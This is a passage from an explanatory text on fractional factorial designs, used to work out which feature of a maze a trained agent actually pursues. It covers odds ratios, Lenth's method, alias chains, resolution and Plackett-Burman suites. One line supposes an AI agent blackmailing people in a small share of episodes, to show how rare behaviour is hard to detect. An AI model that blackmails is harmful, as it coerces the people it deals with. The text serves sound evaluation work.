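| 5 | 160 | 5 | 800 | 0.038 |
| 25 | 800 | 1 | 800 | 0.035 |

Running ten times as many episodes in the same 32 mazes gives about the same precision as spreading the original 800 over five layouts. If every episode has a new layout, 800 episodes give as much precision as an unlimited number in the 32 mazes, where the standard error cannot fall below 0.035. When a program generates the mazes, as in CoinRun, new layouts take almost no effort to make, so there is little reason to reuse them. Reuse makes more sense for text scenarios that each take a day to write.

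Using one layout for all 32 combinations makes the estimated effects more precise, because any quirk of the layout that raises or lowers every response equally cancels out. But the estimates are specific to that layout, and a quirk that changes how the agent responds to coins does not cancel. Gunter describes the same trade-off in laboratories, where standard materials and procedures reduce variation within one laboratory but can make its results harder to reproduce in another.

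### Yes-or-no behaviour

Subtracting one share from another, as in the calculations above, works well when the shares are in the middle of the range. Near 0 or 1, a model that adds up effects can predict shares below 0 or above 1, and the variance p(1−p) is no longer similar across environments. According to *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012), researchers typically analyse factorial experiments with a linear model if the response is normally distributed and a generalised linear model otherwise. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual generalised linear model is *logistic regression*.

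Logistic regression works with odds. If the agent goes to the spot with probability p, the odds are p/(1−p), so that 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The model adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds:

log(p/(1−p)) = b₀ + b₁·A + b₂·B + …

The model can include interactions as products of the codes, as before. Moving A from −1 to +1 adds 2b₁ to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e^(2b₁). This multiplier is the *odds ratio*. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and a coefficient of 0.55 gives an odds ratio of about 3. What that means for the agent's behaviour depends on how common the behaviour was to begin with:

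| | Behaviour at 1% without the feature | Behaviour at 50% without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Odds without the feature | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds with the feature | 3 to 99 | 3 to 1 |
| Share with the feature | 2.9% | 75% |
| Difference | 1.9 points | 25 points |
| Log odds ratio divided by its standard error, 400 episodes | 1.3 | 5.1 |

If the behaviour is blackmail, a rise from 1% to 2.9% is important, but someone who looked only at percentage points could easily dismiss it. It is also much harder to detect. With 200 episodes at each level, the experimenter would expect two cases without the feature and about six with it, and that difference could well be due to chance. The experimenter would need about 5,800 episodes to establish the effect as firmly as in the right-hand column.

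It is best to report the shares along with the odds ratios. Percentage points show how much the behaviour changes in practice, while an odds ratio is easier to compare between common and rare behaviours. Features can also interact on one scale but not on the other.

Logistic regression can give misleading output when an effect is very clear. If the agent always goes to the spot when there is a coin and never when there isn't, no finite coefficient fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. The software may then report an enormous coefficient with an even larger standard error, and a reader could mistake the strongest possible effect for an insignificant one. Penalised regression keeps the estimate finite, and the effect is also obvious from the table of raw shares.

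Ordinary logistic regression also treats all episodes as independent. With 250 episodes in each of 32 mazes, it would count 8,000 independent observations and ignore τ². The model therefore needs a random term for each environment, which it can estimate only if there are replicates or if the experimenter omits some interactions.

### Judging effects when nothing is repeated

To decide whether an effect is real, the experimenter has to compare it with the noise. Stallrich and McKibben (2023), in *Optimal Designs for Two-Stage Inference*, write that the success of a first round of factor selection depends on the variance and bias of the estimated effects and on the estimate of the noise. They add that designers have only recently paid attention to the noise estimate.

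A full factorial without replicates provides no direct estimate of τ². It has 32 responses, and a model with every interaction has 32 coefficients, so the model fits perfectly and leaves no residuals from which to estimate τ². Running many episodes in each environment doesn't solve this, because it provides an estimate of s² but not of τ².

The statistician Russell Lenth proposed a simple way around the problem in 1989. It relies on *effect sparsity*, the assumption that only a few of the possible effects are large. Most of the estimated effects are then just noise, and their typical size shows how big the noise is. Xampeny, Grima and Tort-Martorell (2017), in *Selecting significant effects in factorial designs*, set out the steps:

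1. Take the absolute values of all the estimated effects, find their median and multiply it by 1.5. For normally distributed noise, this comes to about one standard deviation.
2. Drop every effect larger than 2.5 times that figure, since it is probably real.
3. Take the median of the remaining effects and multiply it by 1.5 again. The result is the *pseudo standard error*.
4. Multiply the pseudo standard error by a cut-off value to get the margin of error. Effects larger than the margin count as real.

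Suppose the experimenter varies only the coin (A), the wall (B) and the colour (C), in eight environments, and records one share for each. The seven estimated effects, again invented, are:

| A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

The median absolute value is 0.05, and 1.5 times this is 0.075. The coin's effect of 0.42 is above 2.5 × 0.075 = 0.19, so it is excluded. The median of the other six is 0.045, which makes the pseudo standard error 0.0675. Lenth's original cut-off for seven effects is 3.76, which gives a margin of 0.25, and only the coin's effect exceeds it. A later proposal lowers the cut-off to 2, which reduces the margin to 0.135, and yellow's effect then exceeds it too.

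The original cut-off is very cautious. Xampeny and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments with eight runs, in which four effects were zero and the other three were 3, 6 and 9 times the standard error. With the original cut-off of 3.76, Lenth's method missed 48% of the real effects and flagged only 0.23% of the null ones. The lower cut-off is probably better for identifying an agent's goal, because missing about half of the real effects outweighs the benefit of so few false alarms.

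The other common approach is to decide beforehand that certain interactions are negligible and estimate the noise from them. In the same simulation, using two effects that really were zero cut the misses to 26%. But with eight runs, the experimenter rarely knows of enough such effects, and Xampeny and colleagues recommend Lenth's method. With 16 runs, they prefer using negligible interactions if there are at least five. The full factorial for the maze has 16 interactions of three or more features, which they consider plenty.

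The choice of error estimate can change the conclusion. In a reanalysis of a 16-run experiment on credit card offers, there were three real effects by Lenth's method and five when the error was estimated from the negligible interactions.

Both approaches can fail with an agent whose goal is complicated. If it goes to the spot only when a coin, a lamp and an open door are all there, the three-feature interaction is real, and using it to estimate noise makes the margin too wide. Lenth (2022), in *Analysis and Graphics for Unreplicated Experiments*, states the assumptions that most effects are inactive and that all the estimates have the same variance. The second assumption is doubtful when the estimates come from shares of yes-or-no outcomes and some of those shares are near 0 or 1. The software also draws a *half-normal plot*, which sets the absolute effects, in order of size, against the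 sizes that pure noise would produce. Effects that are only noise fall roughly on a straight line through zero and real effects lie away from it, so the plot is a useful check on the calculated margin.

When there are replicates, the same plot can check whether the replication was adequate. Groemping (2015) recommends adding points for the error between replicates. If those points are much smaller than the smallest effects, the supposed replicates were probably just repeats.

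### Allowing for many comparisons

The full factorial for the maze yields 31 effects: five main effects and 26 interactions. If none were real and the experimenter tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 80%. Lenth's software therefore gives two margins. The ordinary margin of error is for a single effect chosen in advance. The wider *simultaneous* margin is for picking out the largest of many effects, since it comes from simulating whole sets of null effects and recording the largest in each.

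A simpler correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 31 effects, each must exceed about 3.2 standard errors, which is 0.16 if the standard error is 0.05. For the five main effects alone, the threshold is 2.6 standard errors, or 0.13. An experimenter who names the candidate goals beforehand and tests only their main effects can therefore detect smaller effects with the same data.

The same goes for deciding which interactions to include. Analysts often test for an interaction and drop it from the model if it isn't significant. *Multi-Factor Experiments* warns that the final confidence intervals then don't reflect the uncertainty in that choice, and advises choosing the interactions in advance where possible.

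A strict significance threshold makes an experimenter more likely to wrongly dismiss a feature, and they may never test it again. For this reason, the depression trial used a 10% significance level for each component. An experimenter trying to identify an agent's goal can do the same in a first round of tests, provided they then check the features that pass in newly built environments.

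## Building a fraction and reading its aliases

A *fractional factorial* is a chosen, usually balanced, subset of the full factorial, so the maze would need fewer than 32 environments. Finney (1943) introduced the idea in *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements* (later papers often date the article to 1945). In a follow-up on field trials, *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946), he described the drawback that every effect has one or more aliases, and the experiment cannot show whether the effect or one of its aliases caused a difference.

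### Eight environments for five features

To build a suite of eight environments, first write down all eight combinations of the coin (A), the wall (B) and the colour (C). Then fill in the lamp and the door by multiplying columns that are already there:

D = AB and E = AC

These two rules are the *generators* of the design. The first puts a lamp beside the spot only when the coin and the wall are both present or both absent. The second does the same for the door, using the coin and the colour.

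| Run | A: coin | B: wall | C: yellow | D = AB: lamp | E = AC: door | What the spot has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | lamp, door |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | coin |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | wall, door |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | coin, wall, lamp |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | yellow, lamp |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | coin, yellow, door |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | wall, yellow |
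| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | all five |

Run 8 is the training environment. Each feature is present in four runs and absent in four, and for any two features, each of the four combinations occurs exactly twice. The suite is therefore an orthogonal array of strength two, and no main effect is aliased with another.

The generators could also have minus signs, as in D = −AB. The four possible choices of sign give four suites, and each of the 32 environments belongs to exactly one of them. Only the choice above includes the training environment. The environment with all five features absent belongs to the suite with both signs reversed. An experimenter who wants it as a check for unlisted features therefore has to build it as a ninth environment and leave it out of the calculation of effects.

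### One column with two names

Multiply the signs of A and B in each row of the table, from run 1 to run 8:

AB: +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1

D: +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1

The columns are the same because of the generator. To estimate the lamp's main effect, the experimenter subtracts the average response in runs 2, 3, 6 and 7 from the average in runs 1, 4, 5 and 8. The experimenter uses the same subtraction to estimate the interaction between the coin and the wall, so the result is the sum of the two effects. Running a million episodes in each environment would make the estimate of that sum very precise, but it would not separate the two effects.

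Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta (2024), in *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies*, make this point with the smallest possible case, three factors in four runs, where the main effect of C and the interaction AB share a column. They remark that hardly anyone would repeat those four runs when the same effort would cover all eight combinations. But large samples with aliasing are common in studies of public policy, because a law fixes who gets which benefit and when.

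### The defining relation

Comparing columns by eye would be tedious with 31 effects. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, give a shortcut that needs only multiplication. Any column times itself is a column of +1s, because (+1)² and (−1)² both equal 1. Box and Hunter call this column I, and multiplying any column by I leaves it unchanged.

Take the generator D = AB and multiply both sides by D. The left side becomes D², which is I, so I = ABD. In the same way, E = AC gives I = ACE. Since ABD and ACE are both +1 in every row, their product must be as well:

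ABD × ACE = A²BCDE = BCDE

Putting the three together gives the *defining relation* of the suite:

I = ABD = ACE = BCDE

Each product of letters in it is a *word*. The last word matches the table. In run 2, for instance, B, C, D and E are all −1, so their product is +1. The suite cannot estimate the three interactions these words name, because their columns never change sign and so there are no runs of the opposite sign to subtract. This makes the three interactions aliases of the overall mean.

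The aliases of every other effect follow by multiplying the whole relation by that effect and cancelling squares. For the coin,

A = A²BD = A²CE = ABCDE, so A = BD = CE = ABCDE

and for the lamp,

D = ABD² = ACDE = BCD²E, so D = AB = BCE = ACDE

Doing this for all of them gives seven chains:

| Effect | Its aliases with two features | Its aliases with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| A (coin) | BD, CE | ABCDE |
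| B (wall) | AD | CDE, ABCE |
| C (yellow) | AE | BDE, ABCD |
| D (lamp) | AB | BCE, ACDE |
| E (door) | AC | BCD, ABDE |
| BC | DE | ABE, ACD |
| BE | CD | ABC, ADE |

The mean and its three aliases form the eighth set of four, so the sets account for all 31 effects and the mean. Eight is the most sets possible, since eight responses can determine only eight numbers. The coin has slightly worse aliasing than the other features because its letter appears in both generators, so two of the ten two-feature interactions share its column.

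Box and Hunter print the same design with numbers in place of letters. They derive it instead by starting with seven factors in eight runs and dropping two columns.

### An agent that seeks only the lamp

Suppose the trained agent pursues only lamps and, like the earlier invented agents, goes to the spot in 95% of episodes when the spot has a lamp and in 50% when neither the spot nor the exit has one. Its response is then 0.95 in runs 1, 4, 5 and 8, and 0.50 in runs 2, 3, 6 and 7.

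The lamp's estimated effect is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. For the coin, which is present in runs 2, 4, 6 and 8,

(0.50 + 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.95)/4 − (0.95 + 0.50 + 0.95 + 0.50)/4 = 0.725 − 0.725 = 0

The estimates for the wall, the colour and the door are also zero, as are those for the BC and BE columns, because half of the runs on each side of every comparison have a lamp. With 400 episodes, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.04 if environments with the same levels don't differ, so the lamp's effect would be very easy to detect.

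The same suite can identify an agent with any one of the five goals. Each goal has its own set of runs in which the agent reliably goes to the spot:

| The agent seeks only | Runs with a high response |
|---|---|
| coins | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| the right-hand wall | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| yellow things | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| lamps | 1, 4, 5, 8 |
| open doors | 1, 3, 6, 8 |

Any two of these goals disagree in four of the eight environments, which gives some protection against a faulty environment. If the spot in run 5 were almost unreachable, the lamp-seeking agent's pattern would be wrong in one environment but would still differ from every other goal's pattern in at least three.

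To conclude that this agent seeks lamps, we have to assume that the lamp's aliases are small. An effect of 0.45 in the lamp column could also come from the coin and the wall acting together. When features interact in their effect on an agent, this suite can fail entirely to identify its goal.

### What the fraction saves

The fraction requires fewer environments but not fewer episodes. If the experimenter spreads 400 episodes over eight environments, each gets 50, compared with 12 or 13 in the full factorial. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (Chen, 2026) shows that these larger groups do not by themselves reduce the variance of the estimated effects.

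In the maze, running the same N episodes in a quarter as many environments leaves the variance of the estimated effect at 4s²/N. Each environment has four times the weight in the estimate, and weights are squared in the variance, which multiplies its contribution by 16. It also has four times as many episodes, which divides its contribution by four. Each environment therefore contributes four times as much variance as before, but there are a quarter as many of them. Chen finds a small advantage for the fraction, averaged over the choices of sign, when the aliased effects vary from one experimental unit to another. The usual estimate of the variance does not reflect this advantage.

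When environments with the same levels differ from each other, the fraction is less precise for the same number of episodes. In the earlier example, where they typically differed by 10 points, 800 episodes gave a standard error of 0.049 in 32 environments. In eight environments the standard error would be 0.079, and adding episodes can't bring it below 0.071. Building several layouts of each combination would lower that limit, but it would also reduce the saving in environments.

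### Resolution

Some fractions mix main effects with interactions that could easily be large, while others mix them only with interactions that few people would expect to matter. Box and Hunter introduced *resolution* to measure this. A design has resolution R if no effect of p factors shares a column with any other effect of fewer than R − p factors. R equals the length of the shortest word in the defining relation, and they write it as a Roman numeral.

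| Resolution | What a main effect may share its column with | What a two-factor interaction may share its column with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | two-factor interactions | main effects and other two-factor interactions | five features in 8 runs, I = ABD = ACE = BCDE |
| IV | three-factor interactions, but none of two factors | other two-factor interactions | four features in 8 runs, I = ABCD |
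| V | four-factor interactions, but none of two or three | three-factor interactions | five features in 16 runs, I = ABCDE |

The maze suite has resolution III because ABD and ACE have three letters. With five features and eight environments, no other choice of generators does better. Any two different four-letter words made from five letters share three of them, so their product has only two letters. For example, ABCD × ABCE is DE, which would make the lamp and the door appear and disappear together in every environment. The experimenter then couldn't separate the effects of those two features, just as in training.

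Box and Hunter's data illustrate what resolution IV means in practice. They give 16 responses for a full factorial in four factors, so we can compare estimates from the half with I = 1234 to those from the whole. The main effect of factor 1 is 5.4 in the half and 5.6 in the whole, and that of factor 3 is 7.6 in the half and 7.7 in the whole. The half's estimate of the interaction between factors 1 and 2 is much less accurate, at −1.6 compared with −0.4 in the whole, because it also includes the interaction of −1.2 between factors 3 and 4, which has the same column in the half.

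*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used this kind of design to find out which parts of a coding agent matter. It tested four optional components with the generator D = ABC, so the eight versions of the agent had none of the components, all four, or one of the six possible pairs. The main effects suggested that a combination of three components would do best. That combination was not among the eight, so the researchers added it as an extra version.

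Four features in eight runs still leave the two-factor interactions tangled. Finney thought that fractions were not much use for fewer than five factors. From five upwards, the experimenter can arrange for main effects and two-factor interactions to have only higher-order interactions as aliases. In the maze, that takes 16 environments. Write down all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, and set E = ABCD. The defining relation has a single word:

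I = ABCDE

Multiplying by A gives A = BCDE, and multiplying by AB gives AB = CDE. Each of the five main effects therefore has one alias, an interaction of four features, and each of the ten two-feature interactions has one alias, an interaction of three features. The lamp and the coin-and-wall interaction now have separate columns. The product of the five signs must be +1 in this half fraction, so the number of absent features is always even. The fraction consists of the training environment, which has all five features, ten environments with three, and five in which the spot has only one.

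Whether 16 environments are worth using depends on how likely interactions are. The usual justification for a small fraction is the *effect hierarchy principle*, according to which main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, and two-factor interactions larger than three-factor ones. Box and Hunter defend it for continuous variables, such as temperature, by arguing that a response usually changes smoothly. For variables that are simply present or absent, they expect the response to behave somewhat similarly under each version. They also caution that it is usually too strong to assume in advance that certain effects are negligible, and prefer to treat this as a possibility and check it as results come in. This caution seems especially appropriate for trained agents, because training does not obviously favour an agent that likes coins everywhere over one that likes coins only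 where there is light.

### Aliasing without a regression model

Textbooks often explain aliasing through a regression equation, in which two identical columns prevent the software from fitting both coefficients. Pashley and Bind (2021), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, derive the same aliases without a regression model, so a better model would not remove them.

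They start from the *potential outcome*, the result that a given unit would show under a given combination of treatments. In the maze, let a unit be one episode with a fixed random seed. Each unit has 32 potential outcomes, one for each environment in the full factorial, and each outcome is whether the agent would go to the spot in that environment. Let Ȳ(z) be the average of these outcomes over all units in environment z. The lamp's main effect, τ(D), and the other 30 effects are differences between averages of Ȳ(z), as before, and defining them this way requires no assumption about how the features combine.

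As in the two-feature example, the effects reproduce the averages exactly. In every environment z,

Ȳ(z) = overall mean + ½ × (sum of all 31 effects, each with its sign in z)

The lamp estimate from the eight-environment suite adds up Ȳ(z) where D is +1, subtracts it where D is −1, and divides by four. Now follow what happens to any one effect, say τ(w), when we put the formula for Ȳ(z) into this estimate. It ends up multiplied by

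⅛ × (the sum over the eight runs of the sign of D times the sign of w)

If w has the same column as D, all eight products are +1 and the multiplier is 1. If w has the opposite column, the multiplier is −1. For every other effect, four products are +1 and four are −1, so it cancels. The effects that survive are those in the lamp's alias chain:

expected estimate = τ(D) + τ(AB) + τ(BCE) + τ(ACDE)

With the generator D = −AB instead, τ(AB) would enter with a minus sign.

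Chen shows that the same equation holds for each unit separately, not only for the averages. This matters in a simulator because an experimenter can replay the same seed in all eight environments, whereas a patient in a medical trial receives one combination of treatments and the other potential outcomes remain unknown. Replaying seeds removes some noise from the comparisons, but each seed's lamp estimate still contains that seed's own coin-and-wall interaction.

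Choosing the signs of the generators at random doesn't solve the problem either. Chen shows that the estimate is correct on average over the possible choices. But the experimenter runs only the suite given by one choice, and the aliased effects become extra variance. For the lamp, the extra variance is τ(AB)² + τ(BCE)² + τ(ACDE)², and running more episodes doesn't change it.

The potential-outcomes account assumes that a unit's outcome depends only on its own environment and that each level has only one version. The first assumption could fail if the agent carries memories from one episode to the next. The second can easily fail for a level such as "not yellow". The maze agents, for example, reacted differently to red and green lines, which are both "not yellow".

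Regression is still a convenient way to do the arithmetic, but Pashley and Bind warn that omitting an interaction from the equation amounts to assuming it is zero, and that the usual computer output doesn't make it obvious which effects have been merged. An experimenter who fits only A, B, C, D and E to the eight responses will see a coefficient labelled "lamp" with no mention of the coin and the wall. Printing the alias chain beside each estimate is safer.

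We also need not worry too much when the data cannot fully determine a model, because, as Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta point out, aliasing concerns particular comparisons. In a resolution IV design, we cannot fit all the main effects and all the two-factor interactions at once, but the main-effect estimates are still free of two-factor interactions.

The derivation above covers designs in which any two columns are identical, opposite or unrelated. Beder and Diestelkamp (2015), in *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs*, discuss how statisticians have extended word-length counting to designs in which two columns can be partly alike.

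### A half fraction with five training changes

The 16-run half fraction has a close counterpart in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026), which examined whether five published improvements to language models still help when combined. The study concerns how to train a model rather than what goal a model pursues, but its defining relation has the same form as the one for the maze.

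Each improvement is a switch that can be on or off in a small model with about 51 million active parameters:

- G adds a gate to the output of the attention layers and pays for it by making other layers narrower.
- M trains most of the network with Muon, a different optimisation method.
- S adds extra normalisation steps.
- E replaces most feed-forward layers with many small "experts", of which the model uses a few at a time.
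- H replaces six of the eight attention layers with a recurrent memory called Gated DeltaNet.

Sengupta ran the 16 configurations that satisfy I = GMSEH. Five of them have one switch on, ten have three, and one has all five. Sengupta trained each configuration twice with different random seeds, on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text) each time. The response was the model's loss on new text, measured in nats. Lower loss is better, so a negative main effect means that turning the switch on helped on average.

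| Effect | Its alias | First seed | Mean of both seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | GMSH | −0.0964 | −0.0983 |
| M | GSEH | −0.0486 | −0.0506 |
| H | GMSE | −0.0369 | −0.0365 |
| S | GMEH | −0.0190 | −0.0194 |
| G | MSEH | +0.0021 | +0.0018 |
| SE | GMH | −0.0124 | −0.0111 |
| ME | GSH | −0.0094 | −0.0092 |
| GE | MSH | −0.0073 | −0.0068 |
| GS | MEH | −0.0063 | −0.0052 |
| MS | GEH | +0.0014 | −0.0004 |
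| EH | GMS | +0.0012 | +0.0003 |
| GH | MSE | +0.0042 | +0.0012 |
| SH | GME | +0.0027 | +0.0030 |
| GM | SEH | +0.0108 | +0.0116 |
| MH | GSE | +0.0106 | +0.0122 |

The experts, Muon and the recurrent memory gave the largest gains, and extra normalisation also helped. After allowing for 15 comparisons, Sengupta puts the margin of error for a mean at about 0.0043. Four main effects and six pairwise contrasts exceed it. The largest pairwise contrast, 0.0122, would mean that turning on Muon reduces the benefit of the recurrent memory by about 0.024 nats, if the three-switch interaction GSE is negligible. Retraining each configuration confirmed the contrast but could not show whether MH or GSE was responsible.

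The repeats also tested Lenth's method. Applied to the first seed alone, it gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats for the loss of a single training run, and only E, M and H stood out from the noise. The repeated runs gave 0.0036 nats. Lenth's estimate was too high because many of the effects here were real and the method treated them as noise.

The gate is the clearest example of how a single baseline can mislead. When Sengupta added it to a model with all the other switches off, the loss fell by 0.019 nats on the first seed, about as much as extra normalisation achieved on average. But its mean effect across the 16 configurations was +0.0018, well within the margin of error. A developer who tested the gate only by itself would have adopted it for a gain that largely disappears when the gate is combined with other switches. We can't tell from the average whether to remove the gate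 from the model with all five switches on, and the resulting four-switch configuration was not among the 16.

The pairwise interactions don't explain the gap. If interactions of three or more switches were all zero, the gate's effect with everything else off would be its main effect minus the four pairwise contrasts that involve it. On the first seed, this is

0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042) = 0.0007

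The measured effect was −0.019, a discrepancy of about 0.020. Given Sengupta's noise estimate, chance would typically produce a discrepancy of about 0.005. The higher-order interactions, which a resolution V design assumes are negligible, therefore probably have a combined effect large enough to matter here, even though each may be small. The discrepancy is visible only because Sengupta also trained the model with every switch off, a setting outside the fraction.

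## Choosing a fraction under practical limits

Sengupta needed only 16 configurations for five switches. With more features, it becomes harder to keep a suite small and its interactions separate, because each resolution has its own minimum size. These are the smallest regular suites, meaning those built from generators:

| Features | Resolution III | Resolution IV | Resolution V or higher | Full factorial |
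|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| 11 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
| 15 | 16 | 32 | 256 | 32,768 |

A regular suite of N environments can vary up to N − 1 features at resolution III and up to N/2 at resolution IV, which gives the first two columns. *A Catalogue of Two-level and Three-level Fractional Factorial Designs with Small Runs* (Chen, Sun and Wu, 1993) lists 32-run resolution IV designs with up to 16 factors, which matches the N/2 limit. The sizes for resolution V match those in Grömping's *Creating clear designs*.

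Going from resolution III to IV doubles the number of environments and separates the main effects from two-feature interactions. Resolution V also separates those interactions from each other. It needs no more environments than resolution IV for five features, but four times as many for seven or eleven features and eight times as many for fifteen. An experimenter who mainly wants to know which feature controls the agent can often stop at resolution IV.

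Part of the last jump comes from the restriction to regular suites. With fifteen features, the mean, 15 main effects and 105 two-feature interactions make 121 numbers to estimate. No regular suite of 128 environments can separate them all, but Grömping notes that an irregular one can.

### Suites of equal resolution

Two suites can have the same resolution and still differ in how many interactions they mix. *Aberration* ranks them by the number of words of each length in their defining relations. The suite with fewer words of the shortest length has less aberration, and if the suites tie, the comparison moves to the next length. A suite has *minimum aberration* if no other suite of its size has less.

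Chen and colleagues compare two resolution IV designs for seven factors in 32 runs. An interaction is *clear* if it does not share its column with any main effect or any other two-feature interaction.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Defining relation | I = DEFG = ABCDF = ABCEG | I = ABCF = ADEG = BCDEFG |
| Four-letter words | 1 | 2 |
| Aliased pairs of two-factor interactions | 3 | 6 |
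| Clear two-factor interactions, out of 21 | 15 | 9 |

Each four-letter word creates three aliased pairs. DEFG, for example, gives DE = FG, DF = EG and DG = EF. The first design is therefore better, although both have 32 runs and resolution IV.

The ranking doesn't account for which letters the short words contain, and this can matter more than their number. For nine factors in 32 runs, the minimum aberration design has six four-letter words and the next best has seven. In the first design, one factor is missing from all six words, so its eight interactions are clear. In the second, two factors are missing from all seven words, so 15 interactions are clear. Chen and colleagues consider the second design far superior for estimation. Grömping still prefers minimum aberration in general, because designs chosen for their number of clear interactions can have heavier aliasing among the rest. She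 would make an exception only to protect particular interactions. Her advice seems right for testing agents, since the experimenter usually suspects a few specific combinations.

### Giving each feature a column

The letters in a catalogue are placeholders, and the experimenter decides which feature to assign to each letter. This choice matters most in the smallest suites. *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* lists no clear effects for the eight-run design used in the maze, but some ways of assigning features to letters are still better than others.

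With the generators D = AB and E = AC, each of the four interactions involving the coin shares a column with a main effect. The coin-lamp interaction, AD, shares its column with the wall's main effect, so if the agent wants coins only where there is light, the wall will appear to attract it.

To avoid this, the experimenter can put the feature least likely to interact in the place that both generators use. If that is the wall, the generators become D = BC and E = AB, and the defining relation is

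I = BCD = ABE = ACDE

Multiplying by AD gives AD = ABC = BDE = CE, so the coin-and-lamp interaction now shares its column with the yellow-and-door interaction but not with any main effect. The suite still includes the training environment, but all four of the wall's interactions now share columns with main effects. Whichever feature takes the wall's place in the design, only four of the ten two-feature interactions don't share a column with a main effect.

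For larger suites, Grömping treats the assignment as a graph problem. Each factor of a design is a point, and a line joins two points if their interaction is clear. A second graph joins the features whose interactions the experimenter wants to protect. If the second graph fits inside the first, the experimenter can see which feature to assign to which factor. Grömping's software searches a catalogue of designs in order of aberration and stops at the first one that fits.

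Suppose a suite has seven features of the target and two of its surroundings, and the experimenter wants all 14 interactions between the two groups to be clear. The minimum aberration design for nine factors in 32 runs fails because only one factor has all its interactions clear. The design with the next lowest aberration has two such factors, so it works if they are used for the two features of the surroundings.

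Chen and colleagues report that no 32-run design of resolution IV has any clear interactions once there are 10 or more factors. An experimenter with eleven features must therefore build more than 32 environments or assume that certain interactions are negligible. If some interactions can be assumed negligible, a design of lower resolution is sometimes better. For six factors in 16 runs, Chen and colleagues describe a resolution III design that keeps nine chosen interactions separate from each other and from the main effects, which the minimum aberration design cannot do.

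### Twelve environments

Regular suites come only in powers of two. In 1946 Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs whose number of runs is a multiple of four, and the best known has 12 runs and room for 11 factors. Chang and Li (2026), in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, print it in full. Its first row is + + − + + + − − − + −, each of the next ten rows shifts the previous one by one place, and the last row is all minus signs. For the maze, we can take the first five columns and reverse every sign, so that the last row becomes the training environment:

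| Run | What the spot has |
|---|---|
| 1 | yellow |
| 2 | coin, lamp |
| 3 | wall, door |
| 4 | coin, yellow |
| 5 | coin, wall, lamp |
| 6 | coin, wall, yellow, door |
| 7 | wall, yellow, lamp |
| 8 | yellow, lamp, door |
| 9 | lamp, door |
| 10 | coin, door |
| 11 | wall |
| 12 | all five |

For any two features, each of the four combinations occurs three times, so no main effect is aliased with another. Unlike in a regular suite, main effects are partially correlated with interactions. The product AD has the same sign as B in eight runs and the opposite sign in four, so their correlation is (8 − 4)/12 = 1/3. Every main effect has a correlation of +1/3 or −1/3 with each two-feature interaction that leaves it out, and zero with each that includes it. *2-Level Fractional Factorial Designs Which Are the Union of Non Trivial Regular* (Fontana and Pistone, 2007) describes five columns of this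 design with a polynomial that equals 1 for the runs in the design and 0 for all others. Its three-factor terms have coefficients of size 1/8 and its constant is 3/8, so the ratio is again 1/3.

Suppose the agent goes to the spot in 95% of episodes when it has both a coin and a lamp, and in 50% otherwise. The coin, the lamp and their interaction then each have an effect of 0.225, and all other effects are zero. The two suites give these estimates of the main effects:

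| Feature | True main effect | 8 environments, D = AB and E = AC | 12 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| wall | 0 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| yellow | 0 | 0 | −0.075 |
| lamp | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| door | 0 | 0 | −0.075 |

With eight environments, the wall looks exactly as important as the coin. With twelve, a third of the interaction goes into each of three estimates, and these errors are too small to be mistaken for the effect of the coin or the lamp. But small errors can add up when there are many interactions, and in a suite with eleven features, each main effect is partly mixed with 45 of them.

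Partial aliasing also makes it possible to find the interaction, because the columns for AD and B differ in runs 1, 2, 6 and 7, and the responses in those runs can show which of the two is responsible. A model with only the five main effects predicts a response of 0.80 in the training environment, where the agent's actual response is 0.95. A model with the coin, the lamp and their interaction fits all twelve responses exactly. When AD is estimated alongside the five main effects, the variance of its estimate is 50% higher than it would be with uncorrelated columns, which is a modest increase.

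Analysts can't include every interaction, because the mean, five main effects and ten interactions make 16 coefficients and there are only 12 responses. They assume that only a few effects are large (effect sparsity), and often start with interactions between features that have large main effects. With 11 features, the mean and the main effects alone use up all 12 responses, so analysts have to drop some main effects before adding any interaction.

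Chang and Li work out confidence intervals for these designs using potential outcomes. With N environments, n_j episodes in environment j and an observed variance of s_j² among them, they estimate the variance of a main effect as

(4/N²) × (the sum over environments of s_j²/n_j)

The formula requires at least two episodes per environment. It allows the variance to differ between environments, which suits yes-or-no behaviour, but it doesn't account for differences between environments with the same factor levels.

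Chang and Li also prove that the estimated main effects are unbiased, but aliasing is still a problem. They define a main effect as an average over the runs in the design, whereas Pashley and Bind define it over the full factorial. By Chang and Li's definition, the wall's main effect on the agent above is 0.075, which includes the error from the interaction.

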